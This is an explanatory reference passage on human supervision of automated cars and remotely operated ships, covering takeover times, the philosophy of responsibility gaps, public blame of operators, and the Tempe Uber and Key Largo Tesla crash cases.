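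A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so a ten-second handover can't help the driver avoid an obstacle 90 metres ahead. Under the regulation, that time is for an orderly handover, and the system handles emergencies. It must keep driving safely during the transition phase. If a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid it, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre itself. The motorway example is exactly at this threshold, because stopping from 30 m/s within 90 metres requires braking at 5 m/s².

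Ten seconds gives most drivers in the experiments ample time to intervene. For the slowest, how the car stops itself when they don't respond matters more than the time allowed, because a driver who has fallen asleep won't respond in 20 seconds either. But the United Nations regulation allows the car to stop in its own lane, and a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

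### Why watching an automated system is hard

A level 2 driver doesn't get ten seconds' warning. The system may make a mistake without detecting it, so the time she has to intervene can start running out before anything alerts her. She has to watch constantly for something that seldom happens, which people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial automation, and *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) applies her explanation to drivers of level 2 cars.

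Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it more reliably than a person. They then ask the person to supervise the machine and handle whatever they couldn't automate. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that having to intervene only when the software can't cope increases an operator's cognitive load. Between interventions, almost nothing happens. Bainbridge drew on earlier vigilance research, which suggested that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. A night watch at sea lasts longer than that, as do many motorway journeys.

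Drivers who rarely steer also get worse at it, and they have to take over in unusual conditions that demand more than ordinary skill. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year in a car that fails and needs her to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and she catches nine failures in ten. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, so it fails once in a decade of her driving. If she has stopped paying attention by then and catches none of the failures, she will crash as often as before. Real drivers are unlikely to get that much worse, but any loss of attention or skill reduces the benefit of a more reliable car. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

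Experiments don't clearly support this argument. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on the subject as mixed. The 129 takeover studies don't resolve the question either, because many of them didn't document how long the car had been driving itself or how drowsy the driver was. In those experiments, drivers at level 2 took over in 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds at level 3 and above. One would expect this from drivers who know they are supposed to be watching, in sessions short enough for them to stay attentive.

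Outside the laboratory, people don't always do what the design assumes. Mukherjee and colleagues discuss interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with 103 Tesla users, some of whom knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel. They also discuss a study by Chu and colleagues of 26 professional safety drivers, who coped with the software's faults by braking or taking over early and by relying on tips from their peers. Taking over early is a sensible way to gain time, but it prevents testers from finding out what the software would have done next. Even a professional may look away, as the safety driver did in the seconds before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

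### Intervening from a distance

Moving the person to an office adds two delays, because the images have to reach her and her order has to travel back. If the round trip takes half a second, a car at 30 m/s moves 15 metres in that time, and a remote driver in the motorway example would have less than 0.4 seconds left to notice, understand, choose and act. A ship at 15 knots moves less than four metres in the same half second, which hardly matters in open water.

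Remote assistance avoids this problem by leaving urgent decisions to the car. An assistant can tell a driverless taxi that the road ahead is closed, or on which side to pass a parked lorry. She first has to receive the request, open the camera views and make sense of a street she may never have seen. Her help is therefore mostly useful after the car has stopped or while it can safely wait, and a taxi that waits in a junction blocks it until she answers. She can't save a cyclist from a wrong turn that takes one second. If the car relies on its own software to call for help, she won't hear about mistakes the software doesn't detect. A company that presents its remote staff as a safeguard should be able to name the situations in which they can prevent harm, and how long the car can operate safely until they respond.

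For ships, the quality of the link matters more than the delay. Albrecht and colleagues point out that low bandwidth at sea limits communication with autonomous ships, and that an operator can't supervise every decision over an unreliable connection. Under the British government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework*, remote operators at management level should be able to keep the ship operating "within safe levels of latency", decide which sensors and functions take priority when the connection degrades, and recognise when automated sensors are giving the watchkeeper too little information. They should also prepare their teams in case they lose control of the ship during a transfer between workstations or centres. Each transfer is a takeover by somebody who has to build up a picture of the ship's situation.

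The takeover times of a few seconds measured in driving simulators are a poor guide to how long a remote ship operator needs. She has to identify the ship in trouble, read its chart and radar, and perhaps call another vessel before she knows what to do. If she supervises several ships, she may also be busy with another one when the alert comes. Suppose each ship needs her full attention for ten minutes, at random times, on average once every ten hours. With three ships, the chance that another will need her while she is dealing with the first is about 3 per cent. With ten ships, it is about 14 per cent.

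Those figures are probably too optimistic, because ships in the same fog or using the same satellite don't get into difficulty independently. A single satellite outage could cut off all ten. The Norwegian system described earlier would pass the extra ships to another crew, but that crew would have less time left to act and wouldn't know what had happened so far.

### When more time at sea helps

Extra time is valuable if something alerts the operator at the start and she can use the time to learn more. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day, but no alarm prompted them to check. An operator who has been alerted can compare the radar with the cameras, call the other ship or ask a colleague. She can also gain time by slowing down. If one of the two ships approaching head-on slows from 15 knots to 5 while they are still six miles apart, the 12 minutes before they meet become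 18, ignoring the time it takes to lose speed.

An earlier alarm only partly solves the problem. An alert at six miles gives the operator 12 minutes, but in busy waters many ships at that distance will pass safely without her help. If 19 out of 20 early alerts require no action, she will learn to finish what she is doing before checking them. Huang and Pitts describe the same false-alarm problem in cars, and having more time makes it worse because putting off the check usually does no harm. An alert at one mile would nearly always need an immediate response, but it would leave her two minutes, less the time the ship needs to turn.

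A designer could have the system alert the operator twice. The first alert, at long range, would require no response. The second would require one by a displayed deadline, set far enough before the last moment at which a turn would still work to allow for a slow operator and for the chance that she is busy with another ship. She would also need to know what the ship will do if she misses the deadline. In mid-ocean it can often slow down and wait for her. In a narrow channel with a strong current, stopping may be more dangerous than carrying on, so both the deadline and the ship's fallback action have to change with its position.

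## Who is morally responsible when no human could have stepped in?

Some harms happen too fast for any alert to help. Suppose a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger at dusk. A man steps off the kerb with a folded parasol over his shoulder and the low sun behind him. For just over a second, the taxi's software classes him as a road sign, and because road signs don't move, the taxi doesn't brake. By the time the software corrects the error, the taxi can't stop, and it kills him. The passenger is reading. The company's remote assistants learn of the collision afterwards. Its engineers had tested the software at dusk and with pedestrians carrying large objects, but no test had shown this error.

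A court can decide who pays the man's family. The family may also want to know whom they can fairly blame, or at least who owes them an explanation.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, control and knowledge, and trace both to Aristotle. According to Burton and colleagues, a person must have had enough control over an action for it to reflect her intentions, and she must have understood the action and its likely consequences. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, word the conditions in a way that is easier to apply to a case. She meets the control condition if she could, in practice, have chosen not to cause the outcome. She meets the knowledge condition if she wasn't acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Both conditions presuppose that she was a cause of the outcome.

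Someone who lacks control or knowledge has an excuse. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control. A cook who serves a dish containing an allergen that the supplier left off the label lacks knowledge. But if the label listed the allergen and the cook didn't read it, his ignorance is negligent and doesn't excuse him.

In the taxi case, everybody seems to have an excuse. The passenger had no brake pedal and no reason to look up. The remote assistants didn't know anything was wrong. The engineers controlled the software for years, but they didn't know about the error. The software selected the action, but Porter and colleagues say it can't be morally responsible because it can't choose to act otherwise. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because software lacks consciousness or understanding.

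### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that cases like this would become more common as machines learned. He began with ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because she could not have expected it to explode. For more complicated machines, an operating manual describes how the machine will behave, and so passes control to the operator.

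From there the argument runs in five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator has this control, because the machine behaves as the manual describes, or the fault lies with the manufacturer.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a given situation and no manual can tell the operator.
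4. Neither of them therefore has enough control, and nobody else has more.
5. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns from its own camera pictures which ground is easy to cross, and it too falls into a hole. This time the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child.

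Matthias thought that machines that learn by trial and error are bound to make mistakes, so a mistake no longer proves that somebody built the machine badly. He also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

The argument fits a robotaxi less well than it fits a robot dog. Suppose the company's engineers trained the software before release and it doesn't learn on the road. They can test the exact version that will drive, although the semantic gap means they still can't foresee everything it will do. More importantly, the company keeps control of the taxi instead of handing it over to a user with a manual. It owns and updates the fleet, and could take every car off the road at any time. It had a great deal of control over the taxi until the last second or two before a crash, when nobody had any. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for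 selling it without proper warnings. He called this "a different point", but his critics consider it close to the main one.

### One gap, four gaps or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps and that Matthias had described only one, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what happened, or justify it, to those affected. In a public accountability gap, public authorities can't give citizens such an explanation or justification. In an active responsibility gap, which arises before any harm occurs, people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm or aren't in a position to act on it.

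The man's death could involve all four gaps. The engineers may be unable to explain why the software mistook him for a sign. The licensing authority may have relied on the company's summary and be unable to explain why it considered dusk safe. Perhaps no one at the company thought it was their job to check how well the software recognised pedestrians against a low sun. To remedy these failures, the company can record more data, the authority can ask for the test results and a manager can give somebody the job. The culpability gap may still remain, since people who did everything expected of them have nothing to be blamed for.

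Also in 2021, Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a responsibility gap, describing moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. After the taxi kills the man, people can demand explanations from the company, impose sanctions on it and insist on improvements, and they can correct or withdraw the software. People would probably do these things, but that doesn't settle whether anybody deserves the grieving family's anger, and a software update is a poor answer to it. Tigard's denial is convincing if responsibility means this whole range of responses, but much less so if it means blame.

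### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier proposed a different approach, in which people can have control over a system without being able to step in. Their 2018 account of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, such as the reason not to drive into people. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects.

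The taxi didn't respond to the most important reason there was. But a careful human driver may also fail to see a pedestrian once in her life, and nobody would conclude that she was indifferent to pedestrians. Whether the taxi fails the tracking condition depends on whether one judges it by that single second or by its behaviour across thousands of similar crossings, because a system that kills someone can still track human reasons well overall.

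The tracing condition is easier to check, and a company can check it before anything goes wrong. Suppose the engineer who understands the software's error rates has no say over its release, and the executive who approves the release doesn't understand them. Neither meets the condition. The company could fix this by training the executive or giving the engineer a veto. Someone could then answer for the taxi's decisions, though that person wouldn't deserve blame for an error they had looked for carefully and missed.

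Sven Nyholm, also writing in 2018, compared people's relation to automated cars with supervision. In his view, a car can have limited agency because it pursues goals within a certain domain, but it acts under the authority of humans who set those goals and can stop it or change how it works. The question is therefore who supervises the car. For a level 2 car, it is largely the driver. In the taxi case, it is the company, which monitors the fleet and updates its software, while the passenger only chooses a destination.

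This explains well why the passenger isn't responsible. It is less helpful about the company, because supervisors aren't to blame for everything their subordinates do. If a well-trained taxi driver with a clean record looks away and kills a pedestrian, he is to blame, and his manager may not be. When software replaces the driver, the blame he would have carried doesn't automatically pass to the manager.

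### Paying for harm and answering for it

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in a 2015 article that it would be unfair to blame a user for failing to intervene if she had no real chance to do so. But every user, they said, takes part in a practice that puts other people at risk, and it is a matter of luck whose car kills somebody. They concluded that users should share the cost, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

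The cost per user could be small. A company selling 500,000 rides a week could cover a $10 million payment by adding less than 40 cents to each fare for a year. But users would take on only financial responsibility under this scheme. A passenger couldn't tell the family why the software mistook the man for a road sign, and the family would have no reason to ask her. The scheme also suits privately owned cars better than taxis, because a taxi company decides where and when its cars drive and keeps the profit.

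Someone could also take responsibility without being at fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. People would try to console him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. In 2022 Maximilian Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, even after the event, by declaring that they take responsibility for it, much as they can give permission by consenting. He rejected the stronger proposal that a person could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a machine might do.

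The taxi company's chief executive could visit the family, tell them what the company knew and answer their questions for as long as they had any. This would mean a lot to some families, and she wouldn't have to pretend to be guilty. But if she stays at home, the family can't demand answers from her unless she already had a duty to come. It also matters who volunteers. An apology from a rival company's executive would be bizarre, because that executive had no part in putting the taxi on the road. The first executive's gesture is appropriate because of her company's earlier decisions.

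### Who is responsible for what?

Porter and colleagues break the sentence "A is responsible for O" into three parts. The actor, A, can be an individual, an institution or an AI system. "Responsible" can have any of the four meanings introduced at the start of this reference, which are causal, role, legal and moral. The occurrence, O, can be a decision, action or omission by people or by an AI system, or a consequence such as a death. Porter and colleagues mark an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones.

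They divide moral responsibility further into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to an actor who was a cause of it and meets the control and knowledge conditions. Others may then reasonably ask for the actor's reasons. The actor is accountable, and deserves resentment or a demand for an apology, only if the actor also breached a moral duty or failed to show the care people generally owe one another.

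They apply the scheme to an imaginary collision at sea. An operator ashore sees that her crewless vessel is going to hit a crewed ship, but the connection fails before she can change its course. The vessel switches to autonomous operation in heavy rain, with salt on its camera lenses. Its software can't classify the other ship in time, and several of that ship's crew die.

Porter and colleagues ask who is responsible for each step that led to the collision. Asking only about the collision itself would make the loss of control seem to excuse everyone. The operator couldn't send the order, so the failure to send it isn't attributable to her, but she may be responsible if she could have warned the other crew and didn't. The vessel's owner could have had the cameras maintained and could probably foresee what might happen if they weren't. The manufacturer decided that the software was safe to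 install although it would inevitably fail to classify some obstacles. Porter and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that this might cause a fatal collision.

The taxi case is harder, because there is no salt on the lenses. Applying the same method to it might give these results:

| Actor | Occurrence | Is it morally attributable? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Classing the man as a sign | No, though the software was a cause of his death |
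| Passenger | Ordering the ride | The order is, but she couldn't have foreseen the death |
| Remote assistants | Not stopping the taxi | No, since they neither knew nor could have acted in time |
| Engineers | Choosing which situations to test | Yes; blame depends on whether they left out an obvious one |
| Release committee | Allowing the taxi to drive at dusk | Yes; blame depends on the evidence it had |
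| Licensing authority | Accepting the company's evidence | Yes; blame depends on how carefully it checked |

Some apparent gaps in responsibility disappear under this method, because nobody has to find one person who controlled the whole chain of events. A company also can't defend itself by saying that "the car decided". The method reveals roles that were impossible to perform, too. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a remote assistant's job description includes preventing collisions that the assistant can't see coming, the role isn't achievable, and whoever wrote the description is responsible for that.

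The question about the manufacturer, however, is very close to Matthias's original question, and splitting the sentence doesn't answer it. Porter and colleagues write that, unless responsibility can "simply evaporate", it must trace back to people and institutions. They don't argue against the view that it sometimes does evaporate.

Porter and colleagues treat a company's moral agency as ultimately reducible to that of its members, which raises a further difficulty when the information needed to foresee a harm is split among them. Suppose one engineer at the taxi company knew that the software sometimes confused people with signs when the sun was low, but thought the taxis drove only in full daylight. A colleague in another department knew that they would soon drive at dusk, but had never heard of the confusion. The company had all the information it needed to foresee the death, but no single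 member had all of it. A manager whose job was to bring such information together may be to blame. If nobody had that job, we have to ask who should have created it, and there may be no clear answer. Philosophers who think that a company can be responsible over and above its members don't face this difficulty in the same form.

### How far earlier choices reach

When someone lacks control at the moment of harm, philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier time when they had it. The usual example is a drunk driver who hits a child. She may barely have known what she was doing, but she chose to drink and then to drive. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that someone can be responsible for a loss of control by causing it or by going ahead despite it. The drunk driver did both. The taxi company also did both, because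 it built a car that nobody on board could stop and then put it into service.

Porter regards deploying an autonomous system as delegating to it. She argues that because the system takes a person's place, with authorisation, the consequences of its outputs are as attributable to those who delegated as if they had acted personally. They include the developers who set the system's limits, the regulators who approve it and the user who hands over the task. Unlike simple tracing, her reasoning doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the harm. It does require more than merely starting something, which is why someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

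The last of these is questionable in the taxi case. Porter's example is Jacinta, whose self-driving car detects a child late in patchy sunlight and gives her too little time to take over. If ordering a taxi also counts as delegating, the passenger would share responsibility for the man's death, although she did no more than any customer of a human taxi driver does. The person at the company who put the taxi into service that evening seems a better candidate.

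People who delegate decisions to an autonomous system can be answerable for them without being to blame. Porter holds that they are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose didn't justify imposing that risk.

A company deciding whether to run driverless taxis can estimate the risk that they will kill someone. If its fleet will drive 200 million miles a year and it expects one pedestrian death per 200 million miles, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 63 per cent. The company can't then claim that it had no idea anyone would die. Yet a road authority that raises a speed limit can make a similar calculation, and few people would call its officials killers. Deploying the taxis may well be justified if they kill fewer people than the drivers they replace, but the company must still explain its decision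 to the people it puts at risk.

The decision to widen the operational design domain is more closely connected to this particular death. Suppose the company first ran its taxis only in full daylight, then extended their hours eight months before the accident to serve the evening rush. The man died in the conditions that this decision added, and the release committee had good reason to think about pedestrians against a low sun. The justification may also be weaker, because shortening passengers' waits is a much poorer reason to impose risk on pedestrians than reducing road deaths is.

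The case for blame is strongest if the committee accepted thin evidence. Suppose the taxis had driven 40,000 test miles at dusk without a serious error. By a standard statistical rule, that record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a serious error as often as every 13,000 miles or so. The committee didn't know about the confusion with road signs, but it should have known how little its tests could rule out. Porter observes that decision-makers often treat uncertainty as if it were a measured risk, because they need a threshold to act on. The committee may have had to do this too, but it chose how much evidence to gather first.

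Some people may also face a higher risk than the average suggests. Porter imagines a car that fails to see a child in time because its sensors can't distinguish her dark skin from the shadows, so she suffers an injustice as well as an injury. If the company never compared how well the taxis detect people with different skin tones at dusk, its ignorance would be hard to excuse.

Suppose instead that the committee did its work well. It waited for millions of test miles, broke the results down by lighting and type of pedestrian, had outsiders review them and began with a few cars, but the error remained. The comparison with the drunk driver then fails because the decision that led to the man's death, unlike hers, was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. On Porter's view, the death is still attributable to the committee's members, so the family may ask for their reasons, but if those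 reasons are good, nobody is to blame.

Tracing responsibility to earlier choices can also reach too far back. In 2005 the philosopher Manuel Vargas described a man who, as a teenager, deliberately became a jerk to be popular and years later is callous when he dismisses some employees. The callousness seems to be his fault, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen those dismissals. An engineer who wrote image-recognition software for a parking aid is in a similar position if another team later builds it into a driverless taxi that kills someone. Her work is a cause of the death, but she had no reason to expect that use.

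Careful human drivers sometimes kill people without being at fault, so blameless deaths aren't new. But a drunk or distracted driver would have been to blame for many of the deaths that driverless cars might prevent. If the cars are safer, fewer pedestrians will die, though a larger share of the deaths may be nobody's fault.

The careful company's excuse is also temporary. Once it has investigated the man's death, it knows that its software can mistake a pedestrian for a road sign when the sun is low. If it uses the same software at dusk again and another pedestrian dies in the same way, the managers who approved that use will have had both control and knowledge.

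## Whom do the public and the courts blame after an accident?

Even if nobody deserves blame for a death caused by a driverless car, newspapers, police officers and juries will look for someone to blame, and they often choose the person nearest the controls. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to shield the people inside from the full force. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she could barely influence, which protects the technology's reputation.

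The doctor who becomes a liability sink is in a similar position. But Elish writes about what people come to believe after an accident, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability. She expects those beliefs to reach the courts anyway, through press coverage and official reports.

### How operators come to absorb blame

One of Elish's two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water in the reactor and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. The Associated Press did the same the following month, in an article that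 mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

The other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Elish points out that, under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its specification, and only the pilot is left to blame. The same reasoning would clear a level 3 car of blame if it gave its driver ten seconds' warning, even if she was too confused to respond.

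In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish offers two explanations. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the only sign the technicians had that the machine had malfunctioned. An operator is more likely to be blamed if the accident makes headlines at once and she seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

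People outside the autonomous car can be blamed too. Google's early self-driving cars were rear-ended surprisingly often, and in its accident record the company attributed nearly all its collisions to human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case both the cars and those drivers contributed.

One weakness in her argument is that we can't call blame misplaced without knowing how much the operator deserved, and headlines don't show that. The Air France pilots had about four minutes and a standard recovery procedure, so some of the blame seems fair. A few well-known accidents also can't show how common the pattern is. Experiments can at least test whether people judge a human more harshly than a machine for the same mistake.

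### Experiments on blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five such experiments. Participants read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one type of case, the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene. Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales for blame and, in some of the experiments, for having caused the death. The table shows how much higher the human's ratings were than the machine's in these cases.

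| Study | Participants | What they read | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 points |

Participants blamed the human more in every row of the table, but the first row may overstate the difference. When study 5 repeated study 4 with a representative sample, the difference shrank to a quarter of its size in study 4. Awad and Levine predict that juries will tend to absolve manufacturers when driver and car both err, and they suggest that federal rules may be needed. A gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for that prediction.

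Another of their results may matter more to manufacturers. In study 1, a machine that drove into a pedestrian scored 68 if another machine was monitoring it but 57 if a human was, although it made the same mistake in both cases. In study 2, a fully automated car scored 76, and a car with a human monitor scored 60. If people react like this outside experiments, a company can reduce the blame people place on its software by putting a person in the driver's seat, whether or not that makes the car safer.

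People still blame machines in some cases, though. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered the car into a pedestrian, participants blamed the second driver, and Awad and Levine found no reliable difference in blame between humans and machines.

These descriptions didn't tell participants whether the human could realistically have intervened. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tried to fill this gap in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories in which a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time, suddenly asks its driver to take over, and crashes when she fails to. In one story she has been paying full attention. In the others she has been distracted, briefly or for longer, because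 she chose to use the car's screen or because her mind wandered.

Participants understood that distraction had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, but her reduced ability made no measurable difference to how responsible they held her. In the statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver, and 65 points lower for the car. Participants rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference. They did not blame the manufacturer more when the driver was less able to act.

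Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because automation itself makes drivers less attentive. But many participants reasoned, much as in the argument about the drunk driver, that the driver had chosen to use the automation and knew she was supposed to supervise it. That argument is respectable if she also knew how hard supervising is, but most participants probably didn't know that themselves, since 201 of the 250 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car.

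The wording of the question is also a problem. Participants rated how far each actor was "responsible for the accident", and Beckers and colleagues wanted the answers to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility together. Someone who gave the driver a score of 90 may have meant only that it was the driver's job to watch the road. The experiment is therefore better evidence about responsibility in a loose sense than about blame.

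Earlier studies that Beckers and colleagues cite found that people shift responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver has no wheel, pedals or switch to override the car. People seem to care much more about whether the driver had controls than whether she had a real chance to use them.

Professionals may judge themselves by the same standard. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a self-driving ambulance whose crew wouldn't need to touch the wheel or pedals. Twenty-one held the crew on board chiefly responsible for a crash on an ordinary journey, while eight chose the system or its manufacturer and five the fire department. Nineteen still chose the crew for a crash on an emergency run. The sample is tiny and comes from one station,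 but the respondents would be in the ambulance, perhaps treating a patient, when it crashed. One participant would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for what it did.

An overseer's own sense of responsibility can also depend on how many options the system gives her. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, an AI system left them six, four, two or one possible actions, and they had seven seconds to choose. In the last round every action led to a crash. Participants with a single option felt clearly less responsible than the others, but those with two options felt no less responsible than those with six. A rough calculation from the reported test statistic suggests that the number of options accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation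 in the ranked answers, which is a large effect.

This matters because a designer can easily add a second option. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices", which leave the overseer feeling responsible without giving her any real influence. Their system always offered the correct action in the first nine rounds, so the experiment can't show how people would feel if it had hidden that action. It is also less clear whom participants blamed instead. According to the abstract, their ratings of the AI didn't change, but the results section reports a significant difference between having one option and having six.

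### Tempe: the operator convicted, the company cleared

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the software and take over if it failed. The main record of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the table, the step at 1.5 seconds and the alert come from *Blind Spot*, a short article on the crash, and the time at which the software recognised the danger comes from Smart Cities Dive.

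| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detects Herzberg. The car is travelling at about 45 mph. |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane. The software takes her for a stationary object and plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent. |
| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road. |
| About 0.2 s | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing the car. |
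| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left. |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The software detected the woman for more than four seconds without taking any useful action. It kept reclassifying her, and according to *Blind Spot* each new label reset its tracking, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported.

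The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking merely to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, and to rely on the operator instead. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs to start about 1.3 seconds before impact to stop in time, so it was slightly too late to avoid the crash. But braking at once would have cut the speed at impact to about 10 mph, or to about 22 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, and Herzberg might well have survived.

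The operator had been looking down towards her phone for much of the trip. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road, and it named her failure to do so as the probable cause. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means the company could have expected it.

Uber had done little to guard against operator complacency. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. According to Fortune, the unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and the lack of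 measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where there was no crosswalk.

The legal consequences were divided much less evenly. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

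Criminal law partly explains why prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) explains that a crime generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty mind. Prosecutors had a video of the operator looking away from the road. To charge the company, they would have had to find comparable evidence in a series of decisions about staffing, braking and supervision, which different people may have made for different reasons. A criminal court also can't divide guilt by percentage between the operator and her employer.

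The case supports Elish's argument, though it doesn't fit her definition perfectly. The operator had a working brake and probably enough time to use it, so blaming her wasn't a mistake. But she was the only person convicted, even though the NTSB found that her employer had contributed to the crash in several ways. The public story also formed early. Within two days of the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief as saying that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that charges against the operator were possible.

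### Key Largo: a jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

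The driver settled with the victims' side, whose lawsuit against Tesla went to trial in federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla.

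The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's third is about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, to punish Tesla and deter others. So the jurors thought the driver was more at fault, but also that Tesla's conduct deserved punishment. News reports usually give the total of about $243 million, which can mislead because most of it is punitive. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so a higher court may still change the outcome.

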